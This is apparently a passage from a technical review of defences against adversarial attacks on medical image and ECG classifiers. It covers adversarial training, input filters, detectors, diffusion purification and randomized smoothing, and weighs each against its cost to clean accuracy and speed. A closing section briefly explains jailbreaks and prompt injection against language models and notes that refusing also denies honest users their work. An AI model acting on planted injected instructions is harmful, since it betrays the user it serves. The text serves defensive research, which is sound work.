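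A normally trained ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Adversarial training with a single set of batch-normalization layers lowered this by 3.2 percentage points, while AdvProp, which adds an auxiliary set for adversarial images, raised it by 0.4. Xie's group was trying to improve clean accuracy and reported no results under attack. The loss of clean accuracy moved to the auxiliary set, which scored 73.7% on clean photographs in a small network, compared with 77.1% for the main set, and 83.3% in a much larger one, compared with 85.2%.

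### Dual batch normalisation on medical images

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to a ResNet-50 and three kinds of medical image: 3,081 slices from knee MRI scans, 6,691 patches from lung CT scans and 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Their training attack used ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels.

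Adversarial training with a single set of statistics significantly lowered the AUC on the two smaller datasets, and the gap was smaller on the X-rays. With two sets, the AUC, sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary network on any of the three datasets.

The main X-ray test used only 202 films, which weakens that finding. If 40 of them showed a disease and the AUC was 0.85, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.93. Comparing two networks on the same films reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but Han's group called a difference significant only if P was below 0.001, which makes real losses easier to miss. They also split the MRI and CT images at random by slice or patch, so images of the same patient may have appeared in both training and testing.

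The researchers also trained on 1% (1,910) and 10% (19,103) of the X-rays. The dual network's AUC rose with more data for most diseases. With a single set, the AUC for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax was about the same with all the X-rays as with 10% of them. More data therefore seems to help most when the network handles the two kinds of image separately.

Pneumonia was an exception, with both adversarially trained networks less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one. Han and colleagues suggest there were too few cases to learn from, since only 2.4% of CheXpert films are positive for pneumonia. At that rate, the test set would contain about five cases, so the size of the drop in accuracy is very uncertain.

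On 22,433 films from another institution, the dual network again came close to the ordinary one overall, but was slightly worse for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue. This result deserves more weight than the one on 202 films, and it suggests that a small loss of clean accuracy remains.

Han's group also found a benefit unrelated to attacks in the networks' saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. Six radiologists rated maps for 100 images of each kind, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (pointing clearly to it). The table gives their mean ratings.

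| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarial training, one set | Adversarial training, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The maps improved a great deal, but a score of 2 still meant a "doubtful" match, and a 3 meant a definite but partial one. Training with random noise instead of attacks helped less. One radiologist gave those maps an average score of 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the amount of noise, compared with 2.14 for maps from an adversarially trained network. Han and colleagues left open whether better maps lead to better diagnoses.

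### Is the accurate version also the robust one?

Han's group did not show that the network with high clean accuracy also resists attacks. Their only plot of performance under attack appears to come from a network with a single set of normalisation statistics, because they present it as the result of Mądry's method before they introduce the second set. In explaining why dual normalisation works, they also attribute robustness and accuracy to different sets. They say the loss surface is flat with the auxiliary set, which protects against attacks, but stays steeper with the main set, which preserves accuracy.

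A hospital does not know which films someone has altered. If it uses the main set for every film, an attacker can target that set. The shared layers may have become somewhat more robust during training, but Han and colleagues did not report measuring this. Anyone with the trained network could find out how robust the main set is by running PGD and AutoAttack against it. If the hospital uses the auxiliary set instead, it should get the robustness, but probably also the loss of clean accuracy that Xie's group measured. A detector could choose the set for each film, but an attacker could try to fool the detector too.

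Dual normalisation did badly in a later comparison on mammograms. In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) found a clean AUC of 0.541 on one hospital's images, compared with 0.692 after ordinary training, and 0.547 compared with 0.649 on a Chinese dataset. They blame the difficulty of choosing the right set of normalisation statistics at test time. That cannot fully explain the results, because their test attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of a grey level. The attacked images were nearly identical to the clean ones, so the main set of statistics should have suited both. Either the researchers used the auxiliary set throughout or the training failed.

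Hao's own method trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rewards features that correlate strongly with the diagnosis. On the hospital's images, its AUC was 0.693 without an attack and 0.678 under attack. Ordinary training gave practically the same clean AUC, but only 0.588 under attack. However, the method used an attack budget of 0.01 in training and only a hundredth of that in testing, so the results show that it kept its clean accuracy but don't establish that it withstands a serious attack.

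### Do small budgets avoid the trade-off?

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget ε of zero is ordinary training, so a small enough ε must make the loss of clean accuracy negligible. This helps only if an ε that small still gives useful protection.

In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, adversarial training did not reduce the clean AUC of a chest X-ray classifier. The AUC was 0.710 with ordinary training, 0.714 with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, and 0.736 at 4/255. The smaller budget gave the higher AUC, but it cannot explain the absence of a loss, because the larger budget did not lower the AUC either. The ordinary classifier was also weak. It had learned from only 8,000 of the dataset's more than 112,000 films, and the attacked images may simply have served as extra training data. The protection was also poor. When PGD used the full 4/255, the AUC of the classifier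 trained at that budget fell to 0.517, close to guessing.

A small perturbation budget usually reduces the loss of clean accuracy, but no budget is small enough to prevent it on every task. Rodriguez's skin classifiers lost more than five points at 1/255, and Han's networks with a single set of batch-normalization statistics lost accuracy on MRI and CT at about 1.3/255.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) provides better evidence that the loss can be negligible. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues trained networks on attacked images and penalised them for giving different answers to the clean, attacked and contrast-altered versions of the same image. Clean accuracy did not fall on chest X-rays or mammograms, and fell slightly on lung ultrasound. They chose the training settings to suit the ordinary networks, which makes the good results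 for the robustly trained ones more convincing.

But the perturbation budgets used in training were tiny in two of the three tasks. The budget for mammograms was 0.15. If this is an ℓ2 distance, as the paper's formulas suggest, it equals a change of about 0.04 grey levels in every pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image. On X-rays, even plain adversarial training kept its clean accuracy, so the new method was not needed to preserve it.

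### A separate budget for each image

A single budget treats a textbook case and a borderline one alike. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that estimates a suitable budget for each training image. It starts with a small budget and runs PGD after every pass through the data. If the attack fails, the image's budget grows by a fixed step. If it succeeds, the program finds the point where the answer flips and sets

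new budget = (old budget + distance to that point) / 2.

If an image has a budget of 4 and the model's answer flips at a distance of 3, the image's new budget is 3.5. A budget stops growing when it meets that of a neighbouring image from a different class, or when it reaches a maximum that the developer sets.

This could reduce excessive invariance, because images near the boundary get small budgets. But the program measures the distance to the network's own boundary, so if that boundary is clinically wrong, the budget will be wrong too.

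In a test on 400 lung CT images, half of them from patients with COVID-19, IMA did slightly worse than training with a well-chosen fixed budget. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks at two ℓ2 distances. For a greyscale image of this size, a distance of 5 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 5.7 grey levels.

| Training | Clean | Attack at distance 5 | Attack at distance 10 |
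|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.75% | 0% | 0% |
| IMA | 91.25% | 83.25% | 57.00% |
| Fixed budget of 10 | 93.50% | 83.50% | 53.50% |
| Fixed budget of 20 | 95.25% | 21.50% | 22.50% |
| Fixed budget of 30 | 85.25% | 2.00% | 5.00% |

IMA and the fixed budget of 10 differ in clean accuracy by nine images, which could easily be chance. IMA's main advantage is that it sets a sensible budget automatically. Fixed budgets of 20 and 30 left the network with little robustness, and finding the right fixed budget would take several full training runs.

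IMA also lowered the clean performance of networks that outline organs. The Dice score fell from 92.5% to 85.3% for the heart, from 86.5% to 82.2% for the hippocampus and from 80.9% to 72.2% for the prostate. The heart test used only three scans and the prostate test only five.

Another approach discourages the network from moving its decision boundary further from each image than necessary. Dong's group tested one such method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), on photographs of the back of the eye and images of skin lesions. With a large WideResNet, HAT was more accurate than standard adversarial training, both on clean images and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

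| Training | Eye, clean | Eye, attacked | Skin, clean | Skin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 57.9% | 41.5% | 62.4% | 31.8% |
| TRADES | 58.5% | 42.8% | 63.1% | 32.3% |
| HAT | 61.2% | 43.9% | 65.2% | 34.7% |

HAT recovered more than half of the clean accuracy lost on the eye photographs, and a little over a third on the skin images. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, HAT had the same clean accuracy on the eye photographs as standard adversarial training (46.7%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.7%, compared with 28.3% for standard adversarial training. Developers would need to test HAT on their own network before relying on it.

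### Starting from a finished model

Adversarial fine-tuning takes an already accurate model and trains it further to resist attacks. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tune with Dynamically Regulated Adversary*, designed a version for uses such as diagnosis, where they consider clean accuracy more important than robustness. They trained a network on clean photographs, then continued with equal numbers of clean and attacked ones. Their attack changed only the pixels that most affected the network's answer. For the last ten passes through the data, they used only clean images.

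After this fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 kept all of its clean accuracy (93.8%, compared with 93.7% before). Its accuracy under weak PGD attacks, with a budget of 2/255, rose from 45.0% to 64.9%. At the standard budget of 8/255, it rose only from 5.6% to 10.9%, far below the 47.0% that Mądry's method reaches.

Even 10.9% may be too high, because the attack may have been weak. Each of its 20 steps changed a pixel by only a twentieth of the maximum allowed, so a pixel reached that maximum only if nearly every step moved it in the same direction. An ordinary network scored 5.6% under this attack, but the same paper's summary of earlier work lists 0.0% for an ordinary network.

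Hou and colleagues did not test on medical images. Pramana's vision-language model and Wiedeman and Wang's ECG networks also had ordinary training first, but the ECG networks still lost 22 points on one dataset, so starting with ordinary training does not guarantee a small drop in clean accuracy.

### More data, real or synthetic

Robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, so extra data is an obvious remedy. Hospitals usually have far more scans than labels, and robust self-training uses the unlabelled scans. An ordinary model first labels them, and the robust model then trains on these and the originally labelled scans. According to Hao's review of earlier work, this can improve robustness without lowering clean accuracy. However, the robust model may also learn the first model's mistakes, which are likely to be most common for rare diseases.

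Altered copies of existing images are a poor substitute for images from new patients. Hao's group tested MIRST, a form of self-training that creates additional examples by altering the original images to different degrees. Its clean AUC on the hospital's mammograms was 0.630, compared with 0.692 for ordinary training.

Generative models can supply almost unlimited training images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a large network on tens of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. It reached about 93% clean and 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, far above Mądry's original results, although some of the gain came from the larger network. A medical generator would probably learn common findings well and rare ones badly, because it would train on the same few examples of the rare ones as the classifier. Synthetic scans might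 then raise average accuracy without helping the patients an adversarially trained model is most likely to miss.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Developers can also keep both classifiers and combine their answers. If the robust one has a weight of 0.6, the combined probability of a disease is

0.4 × ordinary probability + 0.6 × robust probability.

Take three invented films that all show pneumonia, and assume that an attacker can push the ordinary classifier's probability to zero.

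| Film | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, robust classifier wrong | 95% | 45% | 65% | Correct |
| Attacked, robust classifier confident | 0% | 90% | 54% | Correct |
| Attacked, robust classifier less sure | 0% | 70% | 42% | Missed |

The first film shows how the mixture recovers clean accuracy, and the third shows the robustness it loses. The method works best if the robust classifier has high confidence when its prediction is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

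Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) strengthened this pattern in *MixedNUTS*. They transformed the two classifiers' outputs with a formula that has only three adjustable numbers, so neither network needed retraining. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87. They attacked the combination as a whole, which Han's study did not do. Those results come from photographs, so developers of a medical version would need to check that the robust classifier's confidence follows the same pattern for early and borderline disease. The hospital would also have to run two networks for every image.

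### Choosing the network

Changing the network's design can improve robustness without adversarial training. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an attention block, which gives more weight to some regions of an image than to others. In a ResNet-50, the block made classifiers for skin lesions and eye photographs more robust, but their clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 88.0% and from 83.2% to 81.8%, respectively. In a second type of network, it made the pneumothorax classifier much easier to attack. These results are less favourable than the abstract's claim of more robust accuracy "without sacrifice".

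The pneumothorax results also raise doubts about the test. Both ResNet-50 versions still classified 80.5% of X-rays correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.32, or about 82 grey levels. Either the PGD attack failed or the networks labelled nearly every X-ray negative.

A larger network may be a simpler choice. In Dong's benchmark, a WideResNet hardened by adversarial training classified 57.9% of clean eye photographs correctly, while MobileNetV2, which is small enough for a phone, classified 48.5% correctly without hardening. A hospital that replaced the small network with the large hardened one would gain both accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training still lowered the large network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points, so the gain would not show that the trade-off had disappeared.

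### How to check a claim of no trade-off

A fair comparison requires an ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same patients and tuned as carefully. If the ordinary model is weak, as Dong's chest X-ray classifier was, adversarial training may appear not to reduce clean accuracy because it corrects a fault that better ordinary training would also have corrected.

The clean and robust figures must come from the same model, configured as a hospital would use it, including the normalisation statistics. The robust figure should come from AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack on the whole system. Papers should state the norm and ε of the attack, and ε should be no smaller than in training. As a basic check, accuracy should fall to nearly zero when ε is very large.

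A result of "no significant difference" means little without a confidence interval. If two models are about equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 10% of n patients, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is roughly

1.96 × √(0.10 / n).

With 400 patients, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so a study could easily miss a two-point loss in clean accuracy. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,800 patients. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would be acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

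The same calculation applies to sensitivity, but it counts only patients who have the disease. If a disease appears on 2.4% of films, as pneumonia does in CheXpert, a one-point margin would require about 160,000 test films. Most hospitals could not collect a random sample that large, but they could gather a test set with many confirmed cases of each important disease, including early ones, and report both models' sensitivity at the same specificity.

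## Filtering and cleaning images and signals before the model sees them

Input filters don't change the diagnostic model, so a hospital can add one to a model it bought and cannot retrain. But the filter processes every patient's scan, and almost none of those scans have been attacked, so even rare damage to real findings accumulates across patients.

### Blurring, fewer grey levels and compression

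Most attacks consist of fine detail, so the simplest filters remove it. A blur replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. If an attack shifts pixels by +8 and −8 grey levels in a checkerboard, a 3 × 3 blur shrinks the change to less than one level. The same blur also reduces the contrast of a one-pixel speck of calcium on a mammogram from 90 grey levels to 10.

Another filter rounds the image to fewer grey levels. With eight shades instead of 256, neighbouring shades are about 36 of the original levels apart, so rounding removes most changes of 8 levels. On a brain CT in the 80-unit window described earlier, the shades would be 11 HU apart, but early stroke darkens tissue by only a few HU. Scan noise would push some of the darkened pixels down a shade, so the sign of stroke might remain as faint speckle.

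JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's fixed step, so weak patterns become zero. A single pixel 40 grey levels brighter than a plain background has a typical strength of only 5 in each pattern. At quality 50 out of 100, the standard steps run from 10 to 121, so rounding removes most of the bright pixel.

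ECG filters have the same problem. At 300 samples a second, averaging five neighbouring samples shrinks a jagged attack of ±0.05 mV to 0.01 mV. It also lowers a spike that rises 1 mV in 40 milliseconds to about 0.9 mV, and doctors use the height of such spikes to look for thickened heart muscle. The smooth attacks described earlier pass through almost unchanged. Filters that remove baseline drift can also raise or lower the ST segment if their cutoff frequency is too high.

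The accuracy figures given here for simple filters come from photographs. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) blurred ImageNet photographs and then restored the detail with a generative model. Widening the blur from 3 × 5 to 7 × 7 pixels lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 68.3% and did not improve robust accuracy. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers when saving the attacked images defeated about 38% of those made by AutoAttack. Some published attacks would therefore fail in a hospital unless the attacker allowed for rounding.

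Attackers can plan for simple filters. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the success rate of attacks on a vision-language model from 93.3% to 21.6%. When attackers accounted for the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector leaves the image unchanged but rejects it if it looks suspicious. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a simple one for medical images. It works in three steps:

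1. Run the diagnostic model on the image and record its score.
2. Add random noise of about 8 grey levels and run the model again.
3. Flag the image if the score has moved by more than twice the standard deviation of such movements on clean images.

An adversarial attack relies on a finely tuned pattern, so adding random noise tends to disrupt it and move the model's score back towards its answer before the attack. The same noise should barely change the score of an ordinary image.

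The tests covered children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the back of the eye, with three networks and four standard attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The detection rate fell to 81.7% in the worst combination, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.9%. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract matches the best of the 36 combinations. None of the four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

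Attacks on medical images may be unusually easy to detect. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) reported that one kind of detector reached an AUC above 0.99 on three medical datasets, while leading detectors often scored below 0.80 against some attacks on photographs.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If one of 10,000 scans has been attacked, a detector that catches 95% of attacks will probably catch it. But if the detector also flags 2% of clean scans, it will raise about 200 false alarms (0.02 × 9,999).

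| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean scans flagged | False alarms in 10,000 scans | Chance that a flagged scan is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 2% | 200 | about 1 in 210 |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, average | 94.8% | 3.0% | 300 | about 1 in 320 |
| Needed for even odds | 95% | 0.0095% | about 1 | 1 in 2 |

Ordinary test sets are too small to confirm the false-alarm rate in the last row. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a detector would have to process about 30,000 clean scans without a single false alarm, and the chest X-ray test set had only 624 images.

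A detector's false-alarm rate may also change after installation. *PASA* (2024), a study of detectors on photographs, warns that a threshold chosen to give a certain rate in training is very unlikely to give the same rate on new data. A new scanner could make this worse, because its images may respond differently to added noise.

False alarms also do not fall on patients at random. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) traced some of them to photographs that were already hard to classify. In medicine, the equivalent would be borderline patients, whose scores can cross the threshold after a small change. A detector that withholds the model's answer may therefore do so most often when a second opinion is most useful.

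The effect of flagging a scan depends on how the department uses the model. If a radiologist reads every scan, a false alarm mainly means reading that one without the model's help. If the model clears normal scans by itself, each flagged scan goes back into the radiologists' queue. Assuming it takes ten minutes to check the file and read the scan, 200 false alarms take about 33 hours.

Comparing a flagged file with the copy on the scanner would settle many cases quickly, if the attacker altered the scan after it left the machine. Repeating the scan is much worse for the patient, especially if it involves radiation. A less visible danger is that staff who have dismissed 200 false alarms will also dismiss a real one.

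### Diffusion purification

A purifier tries to repair the image instead of rejecting it. Most current ones use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at each step. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the standard method, DiffPure. It first mixes the image with random noise:

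noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise.

The setting t, which runs from 0 to 1, determines α. At t = 0, α is 1 and the image is unchanged. At t = 1, the image is almost entirely noise. DiffPure adds noise up to a chosen t between 0 and 1, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, and passes the result to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding more noise, by raising t, makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart because the noise masks the attack. They also proved an upper limit on how far the purified image can be from the original, and this limit grows with t. The noise therefore has to be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the image's content.

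A square spot 20 grey levels brighter than its surroundings can illustrate what this could mean for a small lesion. With the usual settings, α = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²). In this calculation, the spot survives if its average brightness stands out from the noise by three standard deviations.

| t | Noise per pixel, in grey levels | Width of the smallest spot that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 5 | 1 pixel |
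| 0.10 | 43 | 7 pixels |
| 0.15 | 66 | 10 pixels |
| 0.30 | 157 | 24 pixels |

When the noise hides a spot, the diffusion model fills the area with what its training images make likely. Suppose 1 in 100 of those images has a nodule there, and the noisy scan still favours a nodule by 5 to 1. The odds of a nodule are then 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. A perfect diffusion model would be right on average across all patients, but it would draw normal lung there about 95% of the time for a patient with this scan who does have a nodule.

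*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "purification error" for a change in the model's answer that occurs because the image drifts into another class during cleaning. Nie's first proof does not rule out such errors, because it covers whole collections of images and does not guarantee that any one image keeps its diagnosis.

Results on CIFAR-10 show the same trade-off. In Dai's comparison, raising DiffPure's noise setting, t, from 0.0075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.4% to 89.2% and raised robust accuracy from 77.6% to 81.6%. *ADBM* (2024) also found that clean accuracy kept falling and robustness kept rising as noise increased. CIFAR-10 photographs show large, distinct objects, so these results are weak evidence about findings a few pixels wide.

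*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) reports that DiffPure has also been tested on a medical task, classifying metastatic tissue. The accuracy and timing figures for purifiers in this section were all measured on photographs and web pages.

### How purification changes clean images

Purifiers often change a clean image more than an attack would. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) measured how much purification changed ImageNet photographs. DiffPure scored 25.5 decibels on a standard measure of similarity, or a typical change of about 13 grey levels per pixel. A purifier without a diffusion model, trained directly to undo attacks, scored 34.8 decibels, or about 5 grey levels.

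Chen and Lu also argue that clean accuracy can understate the harm from purification. A diffusion model pulls unfamiliar images towards its training data. Test photographs usually come from the same collection as that data, so the pull does them little damage. It did more damage to photographs with altered colours. A purifier trained at one hospital might similarly "correct" scans from another hospital's scanner or from patients with unusual anatomy, though Chen and Lu did not test this.

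Some methods vary the noise across the image. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds more noise to the regions that most affect the classifier's answer and less elsewhere. This makes sense against an attacker, but in a medical image the most influential region may be the lesion, which the noise could erase. At the method's ImageNet setting for those regions, t = 0.4, a spot would have to be at least 39 pixels wide to survive, by the calculation above. Taking this risk may not even improve robustness. When Lin and colleagues tested the method on pictures of web-shop pages, it was no more robust than adding the same moderate noise everywhere.

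Shrinking the image can do more damage than the noise. Many diffusion models accept only images of 256 × 256 pixels. Lin's group tested purifiers on photographs containing text that a vision-language model had to read. Shrinking each photograph to that size before purifying it lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 points when the photograph was cut into overlapping tiles at full resolution. A chest X-ray 2,048 pixels wide would shrink eightfold, leaving an 8-pixel nodule one pixel wide.

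Lin's group got the 4.0-point figure by taking a vote over 20 runs, because the noise is random and each run gives a slightly different image. Without the vote, the average loss was 10.8 points. One run took 1.41 seconds, so 20 in a row would take about 28 seconds. A hospital that used only one run to save time would lose much of the accuracy that the vote recovers.

Purification outperformed simple filters in the same study. On web-shop pages with visible alterations of up to 64/255, a four-step purifier kept 85.0% robust accuracy and lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy. The best simple filter that lost no more clean accuracy than the purifier kept 40.0% robust accuracy. In this test, the attackers knew the model but not the purifier.

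### Faster purifiers

Older purifiers were slow because they removed noise in hundreds of small steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) introduced a method that also repeats the whole process, and Nguyen's group timed it with eight runs. NADD needs only 29 steps. It starts with more noise than DiffPure but steers the result towards a narrow range of distances from the original image, close enough to keep its content but far enough to stop the attack from returning. The method from Dai's group blurs the image and sharpens it again in 15 steps.

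Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, trained a diffusion model to go almost directly from a noisy attacked image to a clean one. The model uses a map of the image's edges to preserve detail. This map might help preserve the outline of a bone, but probably not an early stroke, which has no sharp edge.

The table gives results on ImageNet. The times from Nguyen's and Dai's groups are for images of 256 × 256 pixels. The H100 is a data-centre chip, and the RTX 3090 is an older consumer graphics card.

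| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Seconds per image | Hardware | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (2022) | 71.5% | 4.13 | One H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DiffPure (2022) | 68.2% | 13.3 | Two RTX 3090s | Dai and colleagues |
| DiffPure (2022) | 68.2% | about 53 | Not named | Huang and colleagues |
| Lee and Kim (2023), eight runs | 70.7% | 47.0 | One H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| MimicDiffusion (2024) | 66.9% | 146.1 | Two RTX 3090s | Dai and colleagues |
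| Blur and sharpen (2025) | 75.3% | 1.1 | Two RTX 3090s | Dai and colleagues |
| DBLP (2025) | 78.2% | about 0.2 | Not named | Huang and colleagues |
| NADD (2026) | 76.2% | 1.08 | One H100 | Nguyen and colleagues |

DiffPure's time varies 13-fold between the three studies, so DBLP's 0.2 seconds and NADD's 1.08 seconds are not directly comparable. But within each study, the newest method is many times faster than the older ones and more accurate on clean images.

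DBLP lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points from the 80.6% that the same classifier scored without a purifier. The other rows alone are not enough to calculate a gap, because ordinary ResNet-50 networks score anywhere from about 76% to 81%, depending on their training.

Using fewer steps does not always lower accuracy much. Cutting the blur-and-sharpen method from 15 steps to 4 reduced its running time to 0.4 seconds and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. In the *ADBM* experiments on CIFAR-10, going from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points with one noise-removal method, but by only 1.3 points with another.

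The robustness figures for these methods are less reliable than the clean accuracy figures. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 71.0% under AutoAttack in Dai's comparison, but 46.8% under a version of PGD that averages over the purifier's randomness. NADD reached 44.2% on ImageNet at 4/255 under attacks computed through its full cleaning process. The DBLP paper reports 74.8% at the same budget but does not state whether the attacks took the purifier into account. Dai's 67.6% at 8/255 is also doubtful, because the blurring step blocks the gradient the attack needs, and an attacker could replace that step with an approximation.

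### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the other filters lack. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a vote. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021), the program then tests whether the top answer's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If it could, the program gives no answer, which is most likely to happen with borderline patients. With 100 copies and a strict significance threshold of 0.001, a vote of 70 to 30 produces an answer, but a vote of 65 to 35 does not.

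If a share p of all possible noisy copies gives the winning answer, no change with an ℓ2 distance below R can alter the result, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the share of votes into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.25, or 64 grey levels, a 90% vote guarantees that the answer stays the same for any change to the image up to a distance of 0.32. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, that is about a third of a grey level per pixel.

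Covering an attack that changes every pixel by 8/255 (a distance of about 7) with a 99.9% vote would require a noise level σ of 2.3, more than twice the whole range from black to white. No lesion would be recognisable under that much noise. The guarantee is sound, but for large images it covers only changes much smaller than those made by standard attacks.

The original paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), shows that more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but lowers accuracy on small ones. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) suggests this happens because, at some noise levels, the vote can no longer represent every rule that the original classifier could.

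Suppose a model classifies blood potassium as normal between 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L and abnormal otherwise, and the program takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each reading. If the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.1 mmol/L, most copies fall outside the normal range even for a patient at its exact middle, so the majority vote is abnormal for every patient.

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to networks that outline structures in medical scans. The method is slow because the model must process many copies of each image. If the model takes 20 milliseconds per image, 1,000 copies take 20 seconds and 100,000 take 33 minutes, unless the hospital has enough hardware to process many at once.

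### Which delays matter

Simple filters add almost no delay. Dai's blur took 0.003 seconds per photograph, and the noise-based detector only has to run the diagnostic model a second time. Purification takes much longer on medical images than on benchmark images, because medical images are larger. The table assumes that a hospital cuts each image into non-overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and purifies each tile once, one at a time.

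| Purifier | Chest X-ray, 2,048 × 2,048 (64 tiles) | Head CT, 200 slices of 512 × 512 (800 tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, eight runs, H100 | 50 minutes | 10.4 hours |
| DiffPure, H100 | 4.4 minutes | 55 minutes |
| NADD, H100 | 69 seconds | 14 minutes |
| DBLP, hardware not named | 13 seconds | 2.7 minutes |

NADD's fourteen-minute processing time is far too long for a suspected stroke, because brain tissue dies during the wait. Hospitals often use a model in this setting to move urgent scans to the front of the queue, which does not help if a radiologist has already opened the scan when the result arrives. Running NADD on sixteen chips in parallel instead of one would cut its time to under a minute.

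An ECG is much smaller. A ten-second, 12-lead recording at 500 samples a second has 60,000 values, about as many as one image tile has pixels. A purifier as fast as NADD would add about a second, which hardly matters when doctors aim to read the ECG of a patient with chest pain within ten minutes.

In batch screening, even an overnight delay would rarely harm anyone, so the number of scans processed per day matters more than the delay on each one. A mammogram of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels has to be split into about 190 tiles, which takes NADD about three and a half minutes to purify. At that rate, one H100 could process the usual four images for about 100 women a day, so a large screening programme would need many of these chips.

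A hospital could save most of this time by purifying only the scans that a detector flags. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 97% of clean scans would reach the model unchanged and with almost no delay. However, an attacker who got past the detector would also avoid the purifier. The clean scans flagged by mistake would probably include many borderline ones, where a small loss of detail is most likely to change the diagnosis.

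## What hardening and filtering do to language models' answers and speed

Text has no natural perturbation budget (ε), the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. A pixel can change by a single grey level, but the smallest change to a sentence is a different character or word, which can reverse its meaning. Deleting "no" from "no sign of bleeding" changes a diagnosis, yet an attacker can reword a whole page without changing the request. For training, researchers usually set ε on the embeddings, the numbers that represent the text inside the model, but a small change to an embedding may not correspond to any real word.

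The right response also depends on the attack, as He, Wang and colleagues point out in *PIPETTE* (2026). In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a harmful request so that the model will answer it. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in a document, e-mail or web page that the model reads. Refusing stops both attacks, but in a prompt injection it also leaves an honest user without the work they asked for.

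### How researchers measure the damage

Most studies report task accuracy, such as the share of correct answers on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. For longer answers, a judge model often compares the hardened model's answer with another model's and picks the better one. Stilted writing can show up as perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

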